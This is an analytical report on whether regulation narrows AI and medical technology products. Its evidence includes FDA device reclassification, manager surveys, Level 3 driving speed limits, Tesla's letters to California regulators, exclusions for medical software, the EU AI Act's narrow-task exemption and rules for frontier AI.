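None of these studies measured how many functions a product had. Rogers found more devices after lighter review, but a developer could respond to the same change by adding ten functions to one product or by selling ten small products. The cancer study is more relevant because it found that testing time affects which problems companies choose, but a drug for advanced cancer is no narrower than a drug for early cancer.

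Data protection law is relevant to AI because developers need a lot of data. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* mentions findings that companies moved from radical to incremental innovation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. That would be a change in the direction of innovation, but the findings are not specific to AI, and a developer can make incremental improvements to a general system as well as a narrow one. The law also took effect across the European Union on a single day in 2018, so it is hard to find similar companies that it did not affect.

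A technology's age is another difficulty. Across 25 device types that moved from Class III to Class II, including petitioned ones, Rogers found that newer types gained more patents but had worse safety results. A type that was ten years newer gained about 15 more patents a year, but the share of its adverse event reports that involved serious events was also about 5 percentage points higher. On average, safety stopped getting worse only for types that had existed for about 30 years. Much of today's medical AI is far younger than that. If the pattern holds, lighter review would increase innovation most for the newest technologies, where lighter review is also riskiest. But 25 device types is a small sample, and software developers can correct a fault much faster than implant makers can.

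Stern's finding probably carries over better, because it depends on paperwork more than on technology. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* applies the same distinction between unfamiliar technology and unclear application requirements to medical software in Europe. It reports that a lack of knowledge can keep firms, especially start-ups, out of the market.

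Europe has tightened its device rules, which could help show whether stricter review has the opposite effect. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that manufacturers now wait a median of about 19 to 22 months for a certificate, according to an industry survey, but it relies on a model for the effect on innovation. Tightening rules also need not have the opposite effect of loosening them, because a company that has already trained a broad AI model can keep selling it elsewhere after one market becomes stricter.

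The FDA's 2020 move of detection software from Class III to Class II would allow a more direct test. Triage software was already in Class II and uses similar models, so general progress in AI should have helped both. Researchers could count patents, submissions and the findings each product covers to see whether detection software broadened faster than triage software after 2020. The main problem is that triage software was itself a new and quickly growing category, with only two years of history before the change, which is too short to establish that the two kinds of software had been following parallel trends.

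## What managers and device firms say they would do

Patents and FDA records leave out projects that firms considered and then dropped. Researchers can learn about these projects by asking the people who made the decisions. They can also tell some managers that regulation is coming and compare their plans with those of managers who weren't told.

### An experiment on expectations

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) recruited American managers through SurveyMonkey for *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* After dropping people who didn't qualify or pay attention, they had 1,245 managers at health care, retail or transportation businesses with at least 50 employees.

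All the managers read that early adopters of AI had begun to benefit from it. About a fifth, the control group, then read that businesses should think about AI strategy, bias, safety and privacy. The rest read one of four texts about the law instead:

- A proposed federal law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would make firms disclose how they built their AI systems and report the systems' effects on safety, bias and privacy.
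- Their industry's own regulator was taking an interest in AI. Health care managers read that the FDA planned to examine AI products before sale. Retail managers read that they would probably have to assess and disclose their systems' effects. Transportation managers read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles.
- Existing law could already make firms liable for negligent uses of AI or for discrimination in hiring.
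- A California privacy law would make firms disclose how they use and store personal data.

The text about the federal bill gave 2020 as the expected start date, but Congress was still considering a version of the bill in 2022. The experiment therefore tested the effect of expecting a rule, separately from the effect of the rule itself.

The managers then said in how many business processes they would adopt AI in the next year, from zero to ten or more, and how they would divide an AI budget. On average, they chose 3.4 processes and gave 14.6% of the budget to AI strategy and 22.4% to research on new AI products or processes. The table shows how much each text changed these answers compared with the control group.

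| What managers read about | Processes adopting AI | Strategy share of budget (points) | Research share of budget (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal law | −0.55 | +3.0 | +0.1* |
| Their industry's regulator | −0.39* | +2.2* | −0.3* |
| Existing law | −0.62 | +2.7* | +0.3* |
| California privacy law | −0.44 | +0.4* | +0.6* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Reading about the federal bill reduced planned adoption by about 16%. Lee and colleagues conclude that industry-specific rules deter adoption less than general rules do, but the evidence is weak. The gap between the two estimates is smaller than the margin of error on either. The industry estimate also combines responses from managers who read about FDA review with responses from managers who read about lighter regulation.

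All four texts made managers rate safety as more important. The published version of the study, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), describes a trade-off between greater concern about ethical issues and lower intent to adopt AI. Their Brookings piece, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, suggests that managers respond more readily to safety because it is easier to measure than bias or transparency. If so, firms may pay most attention to the rules whose results they can check.

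### More patents in health care, fewer in retail

Plans did not fall in every industry and for every activity, as they should have if the prospect of regulation simply discouraged work on AI. The share of the budget for research barely moved. Managers put more into strategy, apparently at the expense of training employees and buying AI from vendors.

Retail managers planned to use AI in about a quarter fewer processes, whichever text they read. Transportation managers did not significantly change their plans. Health care managers who read about FDA review planned about 3% fewer uses, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Many may have already known about the FDA, and a hospital that buys AI software does not have to get it cleared.

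The texts had no significant effect on plans to file AI patents across the whole sample, but the effects in health care and retail were opposite. If half of the managers in each industry would otherwise have planned to file more patents, the estimates imply that about two-thirds of health care managers would plan to after reading about either the federal bill or the FDA. In retail, the share would fall to about 40% after reading about the bill.

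Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the importance of patents in health care, especially in drug discovery. Approval might also make an invention more valuable by giving buyers confidence in it, as in Carpenter and colleagues' model. But health care managers did not report a significant increase in plans to introduce new AI products, so they may have wanted more patent protection for the same inventions.

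Rogers found that actual patents rose after the FDA relaxed its rules, whereas these managers planned more patents after reading about stricter rules. Rogers's evidence is a better guide to what firms do, because filing a patent costs money and the managers only had to answer a survey. Some of the results by industry could also be due to chance. Lee and colleagues report 132 estimates of the texts' effects on adoption, budgets and innovation by industry, and about seven would pass the usual significance test by chance even if the texts had no effect. The health care patent results pass a stricter test, but the retail patent result does not.

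Planned adoption fell significantly only at firms with less than $10 million in annual revenue. After reading about the privacy law, managers at these small firms planned to raise the research share of their AI budgets by 6.4 percentage points, while managers at larger firms planned to cut it by 4.8 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that large firms' research depends more on the data they already hold.

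Managers who habitually complain about regulation are a common problem in surveys, but this experiment's design should spread them evenly across the groups, so they cannot explain the differences between groups. However, the managers took only about seven minutes on average to answer, risked nothing by their answers, and had just read a paragraph they might have forgotten by the next budget meeting, and nobody checked what their firms did afterward.

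The managers may also not have understood the questions well. More than 70% reported that their workplaces already used language processing, and similar shares reported computer vision and machine learning. But the opening paragraph gives the share of companies with *any* AI capability in their business processes as 47%.

The experiment mainly measured AI adoption, which is a bigger limitation for the question of narrow products. A retailer that uses a general chatbot in three processes instead of four has not made the chatbot less capable. The researchers acknowledge in their Brookings article that regulation could slow innovation at firms that use AI while encouraging AI producers to invest in neglected areas.

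### What device makers said about the FDA

Device makers are closer to these decisions because they choose what to develop and must get it through review. In *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*, Makower, Meer and Denend (2010) surveyed 204 device companies, most of them small and venture-backed. The companies estimated how long each stage of development took and how much they spent per month.

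| | 510(k) product | Premarket approval product |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost, from concept to FDA permission | $31 million | $94 million |
| Spending on stages linked to the FDA | $24 million | $75 million |
| Time from first contact with the FDA to permission | 31 months | 54 months |
| Equivalent time in Europe | 7 months | 11 months |

Without the FDA, a firm would save less than the $24 million. Companies reported spending a little over $520,000 a month during the 510(k) process itself, which took an average of ten months from filing to clearance, for a total of about $5 million. Much of the rest presumably went on clinical studies, and a careful company would have run some of those anyway to find out whether its device worked.

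The 31-month figure comes from only 15 companies that had talked to the FDA before filing, which most 510(k) applicants don't do. The FDA's own average for 510(k) applications was about three months from receipt to decision.

The sample probably overrepresents companies with expensive or difficult reviews. Makower and colleagues recruited mainly through two trade groups that also supported the study, one for device manufacturers and one for venture capitalists. About 31% of the manufacturers' group took part, as did at most about 17% of the venture-backed companies that the other group could have reached. Makower and colleagues acknowledge that companies with complaints may have been more likely to respond, although some refused because they feared retaliation from the FDA. They also infer from the high costs that their respondents were mostly developing new devices that needed clinical data,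 rather than simple extensions of existing products. PricewaterhouseCoopers, an accounting firm, checked the calculations but not the survey method.

Makower also had a personal interest in the subject, as the head of a device company and a partner at a venture capital firm. In Senate testimony, Makower (2025) described founding 11 device companies.

None of this means the premarket approval figure is too high as an estimate of development costs. Sertkaya, Jessup and DeVries (2019) used trial records, FDA data and published research to model the cost of developing a complex device at $526.4 million. Their figure includes the cost of failed projects and of tying up capital for years, so it measures something different. Neither figure is much use for estimating the cost of clearing AI software that a developer can test on stored scans.

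Some companies in the survey reported seeking European approval first because they expected a long and expensive FDA review and wanted European sales to help pay for it. Others reported planning businesses that did not depend on the American market at all. These choices concern where and when to sell. The study's closest evidence of abandoned inventions is an industry analyst's comment that investors were turning down useful technologies because of the regulatory path.

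Firms' preferences have changed since Europe tightened its device rules. In a 2022 survey by the consultancy BCG, 89% of medical technology companies planned to prioritize American approval. The two surveys covered different companies, but the reversal suggests that such answers reflect real differences between regulators as well as a general dislike of regulation.

### What European firms have removed

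The best recent survey on whether AI developers have changed their products because of European rules is *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), sponsored by ACT | The App Association, a trade group that campaigns against much of this regulation. In August and September 2025, the polling company TechnoMetrica questioned owners and senior managers at 557 technology firms with up to 250 employees. It found them through commercial survey panels, which is better than asking the trade group's own members.

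About half of the firms developed AI. Of these developers, 35% had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules, and 60% had not. Of those affected, 63% mentioned changes to data handling, 61% safety checks, 36% interoperability and 33% disclaimers. Some of these changes, such as adding a disclaimer or storing less personal data, may not have reduced what the product could do, so the 35% may include developers whose products lost no functions.

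The answers also cover EU rules in general, not just the AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems had not begun when the firms responded. The EU has since postponed them by 16 months, or by 12 for AI in products such as medical devices, as Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) explains. A firm that removed a feature in 2025 could have been anticipating those duties or only complying with a privacy law that had applied for years.

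ACT | The App Association's summary of the survey emphasizes that firms had to "strip or downgrade features", but leaves out that 61% of all the firms expected regulation to speed up the adoption of AI by creating clarity and trust, and that 59% thought more rules would strengthen innovation. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that in a companion survey, nearly 60% of the European firms blamed regulation for delays in product development, but so did 44% of small American firms. Much of what European developers report may therefore have little to do with the AI Act.

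A newer survey found more disruption, but its sample was less representative. DutchBasecamp, an organization that supports startups, surveyed 155 founders and senior managers between February and June 2026. According to CCIA's *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026), 45% had paused or cancelled features. CCIA, a technology trade group, helped launch the study while pressing the EU to simplify its rules. DutchBasecamp recruited respondents through its own network, partner organizations and open participation, and does not present the results as an estimate for all European startups.

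Some of these founders were reacting to rules that did not yet apply. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports that they often mentioned uncertainty about future duties under the AI Act, and that much of the cost came from not knowing what compliance would require. This fits Stern's finding that unclear requirements can be a burden in themselves. But the published figures do not show whether the paused features would have made the products broader.

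Hub France IA and other national AI associations asked investors more directly which kinds of AI they would back. Their *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) covered 113 startups and 15 venture capital firms while the law was still a draft. ActuIA reports that 51% of the startups expected their AI development to slow down, while nearly 16% expected the law to help their business. Nine of the venture capital firms planned to focus on low-risk AI and two on high-risk AI, according to Burges Salmon's *EU AI Act*. Fifteen firms are too few for a reliable estimate. Low-risk AI also isn't necessarily narrow, since a general writing assistant may be low-risk and a tool that only ranks job applicants may be high-risk.

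### A better survey of developers

A survey could measure changes in capability by following the functions of one product from the first plan to the final release. Suppose a company planned software for 20 findings, trained its model on 15, applied for clearance for eight and now sells six. It would answer yes to a question about removing features, but that answer would combine three different decisions:

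| What happened | Findings | What became narrower |
|---|---|---|
| The company planned them but never trained the model on them | 5 | Underlying capability |
| It trained the model on them but did not apply | 7 | The application |
| It applied but withdrew them during review | 2 | Cleared scope |

The last row would record the reductions that Harrison.ai says the FDA does not track. For each missing finding, researchers would ask whether the developer left it out because of poor accuracy, a lack of data, weak demand or the expected review. They would then check the answers against dated plans and test results, because a founder may find it easier to blame a regulator than to admit that the model performed poorly.

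The sample should come from business registers and investment records instead of trade groups or lists of cleared products. It should include companies that closed, since some of them may have dropped the broadest projects. Researchers would have to keep the answers from regulators, given the fear of retaliation that Makower and colleagues encountered. A sponsor with no stake in the rules would also help. The foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung is closer to this than a trade group, but its *Simplifying European AI Regulation* relied on 15 interviews and a workshop, too few to estimate how common any change is.

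The survey could also include an experiment like Lee and colleagues', but with developers. Each would choose between a product with five functions and one with 20. Half would read that one failed function blocks the whole application, and half that they can drop failed functions and sell the rest. If more developers chose the 20-function product under the second rule, that would support the small model of breadth. A funder could make the choice more realistic by paying for some of the chosen projects.

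Europe's postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties allows a simpler check. Researchers could ask developers which functions they dropped because of those duties, including any dropped to qualify for the Act's exemption for narrow tasks, and whether they resumed work on them once the duties were postponed. If the duties were the real reason, developers should have restarted at least some of that work, unless they expected the new deadline to arrive before they could earn back the cost.

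## Products designed to stay on one side of a rule

Managers' answers about features they removed are hard to check. Finished products are easier to check when a rule sets a boundary that developers can see in advance, because outsiders can tell which side of it a product is on. Speed limits for self-driving cars are especially useful because, like a threshold on training compute, each is a single number, and products clustered just below it are one sign of anticipation.

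### Cars that could drive themselves in traffic jams

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels that many regulators use. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, so the driver can read or watch a film but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car can operate without a driver in some places, and a Level 5 car can do so everywhere.

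The first binding international rule for Level 3 systems was UN Regulation 157, which Future Transport-News dates to June 2020. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the amended text from UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the rule, describes that limit as a first step. Since January 4, 2023, the limit has been 130 km/h. Each manufacturer declares its own top speed within that limit, and the car may go only as fast as its sensors and the conditions allow.

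| System | Launch | Top speed | UN limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi Traffic Jam Pilot | Announced in 2017, never offered | 60 km/h | None yet |
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | March 2021 | 50 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | 2022 | 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | March 2024 | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Drive Pilot after an update | Early 2025 | 95 km/h | 130 km/h |

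Only the first version of Drive Pilot fits the description of a product built up to the limit. Honda's system stopped short of it. Kagawa Prefectural Police's *自動運転車（自動運転レベル３）が走行できるようになります。* (2020), a notice to Japanese drivers, lists the system's operating conditions. The car had to be in a traffic jam on an expressway, with vehicles in front and behind, and without heavy rain, snow, fog or strong glare. The system would start below about 30 km/h and run up to about 50 km/h. The Japanese transport ministry approved the system, and the ministry's safety standards, as Honda (2020) summarizes them, let operating conditions vary with each system's performance and include no speed limit.

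Honda (2021) reports that the company tested even this modest function by simulating about 10 million traffic situations and driving 1.3 million kilometers on expressways. It then built 100 of the cars and offered them only for lease.

Audi had settled on 60 km/h before the UN rule existed. Motor Authority reports that Audi designed its system for stop-and-go traffic at up to that speed and planned to wait for governments to write rules for it. The regulators may therefore have based their limit on what carmakers were already developing. Audi gave up on the system in May 2020. It told Autovista24 (*Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy*, 2020) that no country could approve such a function for a production car, and also mentioned the timing of its model cycle. The UN adopted its rule the following month, too late for the system Audi had designed in expectation of one.

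Stopping distances give carmakers a reason to start with low speeds, regardless of the law. UNECE's text treats a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 meters per second squared could not prevent it. A car braking at that rate needs about 28 meters to stop from 60 km/h, 70 meters from 95 km/h and 130 meters from 130 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the brakes come on. At the new limit of 130 km/h, the sensors have to recognize an obstacle nearly five times as far away as at the old limit of 60 km/h.

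Carmakers had plenty of warning that the limit would rise. Germany proposed 130 km/h in September 2020, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020) reproduces a session report in which experts from ten other countries and the European Commission were "rather supportive". But faster systems weren't ready when the limit rose in January 2023. BMW launched a 60 km/h system 14 months later, and Mercedes-Benz didn't get approval for 95 km/h until December 2024. The company says in *Approved* (2024) that it wants to reach 130 km/h by the end of the decade. For most of this period, then, something other than the UN limit was keeping these cars slow, most likely the technology or the work of proving it safe.

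The same announcement contains evidence that regulation did hold the product back for some time. Mercedes-Benz could raise the speed of cars it had already sold without changing any components, so the hardware had been capable of more than 60 km/h. The date when the software was ready is missing. If the company had a safe 95 km/h version in 2022, the limit was keeping it from customers, but if it finished that version in late 2024, the limit was irrelevant by then.

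After the German approval, Mercedes-Benz told Carscoops that the system would remain limited to 60 km/h in the United States until regulators there approved a higher speed. As with Harrison.ai's X-ray software, the developer had already built the more capable version, and the regulator affected where the company could offer that version.

### Why carmakers went back to driver assistance

Both German companies have since retreated from Level 3. BMW left its system out of the 2026 version of the 7 Series because customers saw limited benefit and few wanted it, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. The option cost €6,000 and let the driver look away from the road only on motorways, at speeds that mostly occur in traffic jams.

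Mercedes-Benz dropped Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class. It told WardsAuto that certifying a Level 3 car state by state in the US was difficult, and that it had reconsidered what the system was worth to customers. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites rising costs and supplier changes. Honda announced plans to extend Level 3 across a new line of electric cars (Honda, 2025), but canceled those cars in March 2026. Top Gear's *Oh no, Honda has cancelled its wedgy 0 Series electric cars* (2026) gives tariffs and weak competitiveness in Asia as the reasons, so this cancellation is not evidence about the effect of driving rules.

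Mercedes-Benz replaced Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which does more. According to WardsAuto, the new system handles city traffic and changes lanes by itself, whereas the American version of Drive Pilot worked only up to 40 mph in California and Nevada. But the new system is a form of Level 2, so the driver has to supervise it. It also lacks the backup steering, braking and power that would keep the car safe if something failed. To turn it into a Level 3 system, Mercedes-Benz would mostly need to add those backups.

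The line between Levels 2 and 3 therefore gives carmakers a reason to build broad systems. A company that takes responsibility for the driving has to prove that its car is safe without supervision, which is much easier for traffic jams than for city driving. If the driver stays responsible, the company can offer help almost everywhere. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets separate approval requirements for driver assistance, but the maker doesn't have to show that the car can drive safely without the driver's attention.

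Mercedes-Benz still plans a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph), the current UN limit. That is also the recommended speed on German motorways, so a company might well choose it to suit customers.

### Tesla's letters to California

Tesla has sold a very broad Level 2 system under the name Full Self-Driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates autonomous vehicles, which it defines as those with Level 3, 4 or 5 technology, according to Land Line. Companies testing such vehicles, including Waymo, have used professionally trained safety drivers and reported every crash to the DMV. They also report "disengagements", when the system fails or a human has to step in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets* (2022). Because Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, Tesla could let customers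 try it on public roads without trained safety drivers or these reports.

The DMV repeatedly asked Tesla what the software could do. In November 2020 Tesla replied that a test version could not recognize or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather, unmapped roads and several other things, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous*.

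Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* quotes a second letter, from December, in which Tesla's lawyer wrote that the company did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT to the system". The DDT, or "dynamic driving task", is all the steering, braking and accelerating. The final release of City Streets, the part of the software that drives in towns, would therefore stay at Level 2. Tesla promised to get any required permits before it released Level 3 features to the public.

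These letters show that Tesla knew where the line was and told the regulator it would stay on one side of it, but they don't show whether Tesla could have crossed it. The best evidence on that question is a DMV official's memo of a March 2021 call, which California DMV (2021) released along with the agency's reply. The DMV asked about Elon Musk's prediction of Level 5 by the end of the year, and a Tesla engineer answered that the prediction did not match "engineering reality". The engineer said the cars would have to drive one or two million miles between driver interventions to move above Level 2.

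At that point, 824 vehicles had driven about 153,000 miles with the feature. That was far too little driving to demonstrate such a rate, even if no driver had ever stepped in. The technology's limits are enough to explain why Tesla stayed at Level 2 in 2021, although a company that wants to avoid needing a permit also has a reason to stress those limits to the agency that issues permits.

The DMV accepted Tesla's classification. In a letter of April 21, 2021, it noted that Tesla had described the feature as Level 2 "notwithstanding other public messaging", and reminded the company of its promise to apply for permits if it developed anything above that level. In January 2022 the agency's director told a state senator that the software fell outside the rules for autonomous vehicles because it needed a human operator, but promised to revisit that position.

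Critics thought the DMV should have considered what Tesla was trying to make its software do, not just what it could do at the time. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith draws this distinction in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*. Every automated car needs a supervising driver during testing, so a rule that exempted cars because they needed a driver would exempt every test with a driver on board. Smith concludes that Tesla's software functioned as driver assistance but was meant to become automated driving, and that the testing rules should have applied. Steven Shladover, a research engineer whose group advised the DMV, likewise told the Los Angeles Times that Tesla's "design intent" was autonomous driving.

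If they are right, Tesla pursued the same goal as Waymo but kept a human responsible along the way. The rules would have affected how Tesla tested the software and who supervised it, without leading Tesla to design a less ambitious product to avoid them.

The technical explanation should weaken as the software improves. In August 2026, TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* reported that the system was still at Level 2. The 95% figure doesn't measure safety, because a driver can use the software for a whole trip and still have to correct it twice. The number of miles between necessary corrections would be much more informative. If that number passed the engineer's one or two million miles and Tesla still kept the driver responsible, the rules or the fear of liability would explain this better than the technology.

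Regulators have had a clearer effect on the product's name. In December 2025 the California DMV decided that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the second name. According to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026), the product is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, but its American name hasn't changed.

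### Medical software that needs no review

Medical software in the US is subject to a similar line, and developers can often choose their side of it by how they describe the product. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes several kinds of software from the FDA's definition of a medical device, and two of these exclusions matter most for AI.

The first is for clinical decision support, which helps a health care professional decide what to do. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

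- It does not analyze medical images or signals from lab tests and sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the reasons for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

These conditions give developers a reason to work with text instead of scans, to sell to doctors instead of patients, and to show the evidence behind each suggestion. Showing the evidence makes software easier to check in use, which approval for a narrow claim often does not. The exclusion may also help explain why so few devices on the FDA's list work from electronic health records.

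The FDA's interpretation of the conditions adds further incentives. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation generally did not qualify, but software that gave a list of options could. Developers therefore had a reason to add options even when their software produced one answer with high confidence. In January 2026 the FDA announced that it would not generally enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Developers can now drop the extra options in those cases without changing the underlying model.

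The second exclusion, for general wellness, covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. It mainly rewards companies for making modest claims. A company can say that its app helps users sleep better, but if it says that the app detects sleep apnea, the app is a device.

The January 2026 guidance also widened the FDA's policy on wellness products. According to the Cato Institute, a wearable with an optical sensor can now estimate blood pressure or blood oxygen for wellness purposes without the FDA treating it as a device. The same sensor would need review if its maker sold it for managing high blood pressure. Cato also points out that a later administration could reverse such guidance. That makes it a weak basis for a product that takes years to develop, but a software company can rewrite its claims quickly if the policy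 changes.

Some products get lenient treatment even though they fit the definition of a device. Symptom checkers, for example, take a patient through a series of questions and return a ranked list of possible conditions. According to the Cato essay, the FDA has said it will not enforce its requirements against them. This gives developers a reason to build questionnaires that end in several possible conditions.

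### When a chatbot has the easier path

A start-up that builds an app to estimate the chance of melanoma from photographs of moles needs FDA authorization before selling it. The app analyzes images and its purpose is diagnosis, so neither exclusion applies, even though the app does only one thing and a developer can test it against biopsies.

A general chatbot can look at the same photograph and discuss whether the mole looks dangerous. If its maker sells it as a general-purpose assistant and tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis, it will probably stay outside FDA review. The Cato essay makes this point about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which it says millions of Americans use for health questions. The FDA can disregard a disclaimer if a company's advertising shows a medical purpose. Still, a company that never advertises one is in a much better position than the start-up, even though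 its chatbot's medical abilities are far broader and harder to validate.

In this case, the FDA's reliance on intended use favors general systems over narrow ones, the opposite of what the agency's critics usually predict. It may also discourage companies from testing chatbots for medical use, for the same reason it discourages them from tuning chatbots for that use.

Cost seems an unlikely motive for the largest AI companies. The Cato essay objects to a cost in the millions but puts the simplest software clearances at a few hundred thousand dollars, which is trivial for a company like OpenAI. Its argument about time is stronger, because review can take up to a year and AI companies release new models every few months, so a chatbot might be out of date before the FDA cleared it. A start-up would have to worry about both the cost and the delay.

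### Europe's exemption for "narrow procedural" tasks

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit reward for narrowness of any of these rules. It lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, school admissions and credit scoring, and treats systems for those uses as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, document the system and arrange for human oversight, among other duties. Article 6(3) lets a system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four kinds of work:

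- It performs "a narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents into categories or spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a document.
- It looks for patterns in people's past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing their judgment.
- It does preparatory work for a later assessment, such as translating the papers.

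A tool that only ranks job applicants would not qualify for the exemption, because the ranking influences who gets the job. To qualify, a system must leave the judgment to people, much as Level 2 driving automation leaves the driver responsible.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however small its task. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate a person automatically, for example by predicting how well they will work. A company selling recruitment software might therefore keep its model unchanged but sell document sorting as a separate product without applicant scores, even if the model could easily produce them.

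The exemption does not help makers of radiology software, because it covers only the Act's list of sensitive uses. AI in medical devices becomes high-risk by a separate route, which depends on whether an outside body has to assess the device. A radiology company therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category by saying that its detection tool performs a narrow procedural task.

Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption from the high-risk duties, but they have to document their reasons and register the system. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, postponed the duties for the listed uses to December 2027, so until then the exemption saves a company little except preparation. The European Commission had also proposed ending registration for exempt systems. A public register of these systems would be valuable to researchers because it would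 show which products stayed outside the high-risk duties.

### Utah's short list of acne treatments

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which AI can issue new prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Nolla Health, which supplies the AI, says this is a first for the United States. The AI treats only acne and can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments.

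A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious problem, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, the plausible maximum falls to about 0.6%. A trial this small can be useful because it covers only a short list of mild treatments. A 0.6% rate might be acceptable when the worst likely outcome is irritated skin, but it would be far too high for drugs that can kill.

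Like the limits on triage software, the list is easy to enforce even on a general model, because separate software can block any prescription that isn't on it.

Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. That permission covers many more drugs, but the AI has less to decide because a clinician has already chosen the drug for that patient. The number of drugs or findings a permission covers therefore doesn't measure how much the AI is allowed to decide.

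### How much each case reveals about motive

Drive Pilot is the most informative case about timing because its top speed did not increase until almost two years after the rule's speed limit rose. That gap is strong evidence that Mercedes-Benz was not simply waiting for permission in Europe. The company's test records from before 2023 could show whether the rule had delayed a faster version until then.

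Tesla left a better record in writing than the other companies, but it was writing to a regulator whose permit requirements it wanted to avoid. The engineer's figure is more useful because it gives a technical standard that outsiders could later compare with performance.

With wellness products and chatbots, motive is harder to establish because the design may not change. A company can change which side of a rule a product falls on by rewriting its website, and the new wording could reflect legal advice or just what customers want to hear. A change in the software soon after the January 2026 guidance would be better evidence. For example, researchers could check whether decision-support tools that used to list several options now give one, and whether tools that the guidance doesn't cover changed in the same way.

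Utah wrote the limits into its permission, so the rules clearly shaped what the product may do. Whether they also shaped what Nolla wanted to build depends on who proposed the short list of drugs. If Nolla asked for more drugs and the state refused, the state narrowed the product. But if Nolla asked only for acne creams because it expected the state to refuse other drugs, it was anticipating regulation, and its early plans might be the only record of that.

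## What frontier AI developers have changed in expectation of regulation

Utah's permission lists the drugs that Nolla's AI may prescribe, but frontier AI developers mostly face rules that apply to a whole model or company. By late 2026, five such rules were in force or close enough to taking effect that developers could plan for them.

| Rule | What it covers | Main requirements | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
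| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
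| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | Give the government up to 30 days' access before release, on a formally voluntary basis | Signed in June 2026 |

The state laws mostly require disclosure, and their penalties are small. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts New York's maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. The laws' future is also uncertain. Morrison Foerster (2025) describes a federal order directing the Commerce Department to list state AI laws that conflict with the Trump administration's lighter approach, so that a task force could challenge them.

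None of these rules requires developers to get permission for each thing a model can do. A developer doesn't need a second safety framework if its model writes poetry as well as code, whereas a radiology company needs more test cases for each finding it adds to its product. Dangerous abilities are the exception, because a developer has more risks to assess if its model is good at hacking. We should expect these rules to have little effect on how general models are, and more effect on particular skills and who can use them. Proposals in Congress to require approval before release could change this.

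### A threshold that developers cannot see

The American rule is the hardest to design around. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other partners, and help choose which partners get it early.

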